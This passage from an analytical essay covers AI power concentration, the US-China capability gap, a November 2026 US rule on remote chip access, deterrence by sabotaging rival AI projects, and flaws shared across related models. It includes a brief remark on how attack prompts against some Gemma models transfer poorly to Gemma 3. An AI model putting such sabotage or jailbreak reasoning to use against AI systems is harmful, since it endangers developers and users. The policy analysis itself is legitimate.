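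Having several companies also does little for people outside them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says that power is still fairly widely spread, with no country accounting for more than a quarter of the world's economic output and no company for as much as 1 per cent. It warns that leading AI projects could run millions of superintelligent systems that replace human workers, leaving most people with much less economic and political power. Most people would lose that power even if three companies controlled those systems instead of one. All three leading companies are also American, so a single government could in principle direct them all. A balance among the companies would therefore not create one among states, or between a government and its citizens.

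Merging the American developers into one national project would be even worse on this count, because it would leave no domestic rival at the same level. But it would also stop the companies from racing each other and leave one set of secrets to guard instead of several. I would be more confident about whether merging is better or worse if the comparison held the models' ability constant, since a project with everyone's chips might reach a dangerous level sooner.

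### Why the balance might fail

An ice hockey team that is one goal behind near the end of a game often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes conceding another goal more likely, but losing by two is no worse than losing by one. Similarly, a developer that expects to lose a decisive race might catch up by skipping safety tests, and if the gamble goes wrong, much of the damage falls on other people.

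A leader can face the opposite temptation. Suppose a state thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning a confrontation today but only a 30 per cent chance in a year. If it believes a confrontation is coming anyway, it has a reason to start one now. Some Americans argued in the late 1940s for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal, but President Truman's government rejected the idea.

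Both arguments depend on developers believing that the next lead will be permanent. AI companies have lost first place many times since 2023 without doing anything drastic, presumably because they expected to win it back. Regular turnover therefore has a calming effect as long as developers expect it to continue. If they come to believe that whoever leads next year will lead for good, that effect will disappear, possibly before anyone's lead has grown.

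Drastic action is also more plausible for states than for companies. A company that fears being overtaken can release a model early, stop selling its best model to rivals or reserve it for its own research. A state can restrict exports, sabotage a foreign project or use force.

### The gap between the United States and China

Estimates of how far China trails the frontier vary widely. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a lag of four months, citing a study by Mozilla. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put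 the gap at around 3 per cent, though the newspaper is owned by the Chinese state and has an interest in reporting a small gap.

A small difference in score can amount to a long delay. On Epoch's index, the better of Thinking Machines' two Inkling models scored less than 8 per cent below Claude Fable 5, a gap equal to more than ten months of progress.

The gap also depends on which ability is measured. Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it probably the most capable Chinese model, and it was about level with Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index. But in British and American government tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s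 Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tests whether a model can build a complete working attack from a known software flaw. That ability matters more to the balance between states than a general average does.

### The American rule on remote use of chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this way of getting round the limits, according to the Commerce Department bureau that issued it (BIS, 2026).

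Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, while frontier developers train on tens of thousands.

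Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. American companies are exempt from this requirement.

The effect could be large for some developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Moonshot model came out four months behind the frontier, it would be ten months behind just before the next release if releases were six months apart, and 16 months behind if they were 12 months apart. Other Chinese companies would release models in between, so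 the national gap would grow by less. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months.

At the current pace, a nine-month lag is a factor of 5.7 in task length, compared with 2.2 for a four-month lag. A longer lead would give American companies more room for caution. The wait of up to 90 days that Amodei proposed would use up most of a four-month lead but only a third of a nine-month one. But a Chinese government that expected to fall steadily further behind would have more reason to gamble or to interfere with American projects. Which effect is stronger depends on whether American companies would spend the extra time on safety, which the rule does not require.

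### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival attempting such a monopoly would disable the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by force. Because each state expects this, none makes the attempt. The three say that MAIM may soon exist and that governments could make it more stable, and they deny advocating attacks.

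For this to work, states must be able to see a dangerous project, damage it without starting a war, and agree roughly on what would provoke an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could prevent a race but questions whether sabotage will remain possible. If developers protect their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike is left, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

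Detecting the project in time may be just as hard. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a training run looks much like any other use of a data centre. If a state discovers a project three months late, the project's time horizon will have grown by a factor of 1.8 at today's pace, or by a factor of eight if it doubles every month. Deterrence would therefore become less reliable as progress became more dangerous.

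The threat also has to be mutual. If American models are much better at cyberattacks than Chinese ones, American agencies may be able to carry out sabotage more easily and defend against it better. The test results are only weak evidence of such an imbalance, because China has skilled human hackers and doesn't depend on Kimi K3.

Some researchers want a third power alongside the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" outside those two countries build frontier AI together, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. This would give the bridge powers more say in how the world governs AI and make them less dependent on either country. It would also add another party to any agreement to slow AI development. But reaching the frontier is difficult, and even Meta had not managed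 it after a year of heavy spending.

### Flaws that several models share

Developers can back one another up only if their models fail in different ways. Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system that has a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the systems are unrelated, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one hospital has a problem, but practically no chance that all ten do. If all ten systems come from the same base model and inherit its flaws, the chance of any problem falls to 1 per cent, but a problem would affect every hospital at once. The average number of affected hospitals is the same in both cases, but when the flaw is shared, there is no unaffected hospital to take over the work.

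Many systems do share an origin, such as the many models built on Qwen and the thousands of business products that run on a few closed models. Distillation can link competitors in a similar way, because it can copy mistakes along with abilities. If twenty developers all distilled the same three models, their models would vary less than the number of developers suggests. A company that uses one developer's model to check another's work has the same problem if both models tend to miss the same errors.

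Related models don't share every weakness, however. Few of the prompts that Mitra found against other Gemma models worked on Gemma 3, even though Google had made all the models. An attacker who wanted to break many related systems would often need a new search for each, at least where developers had retrained them substantially. The attacker wouldn't need a new search for copies that customers run unchanged.
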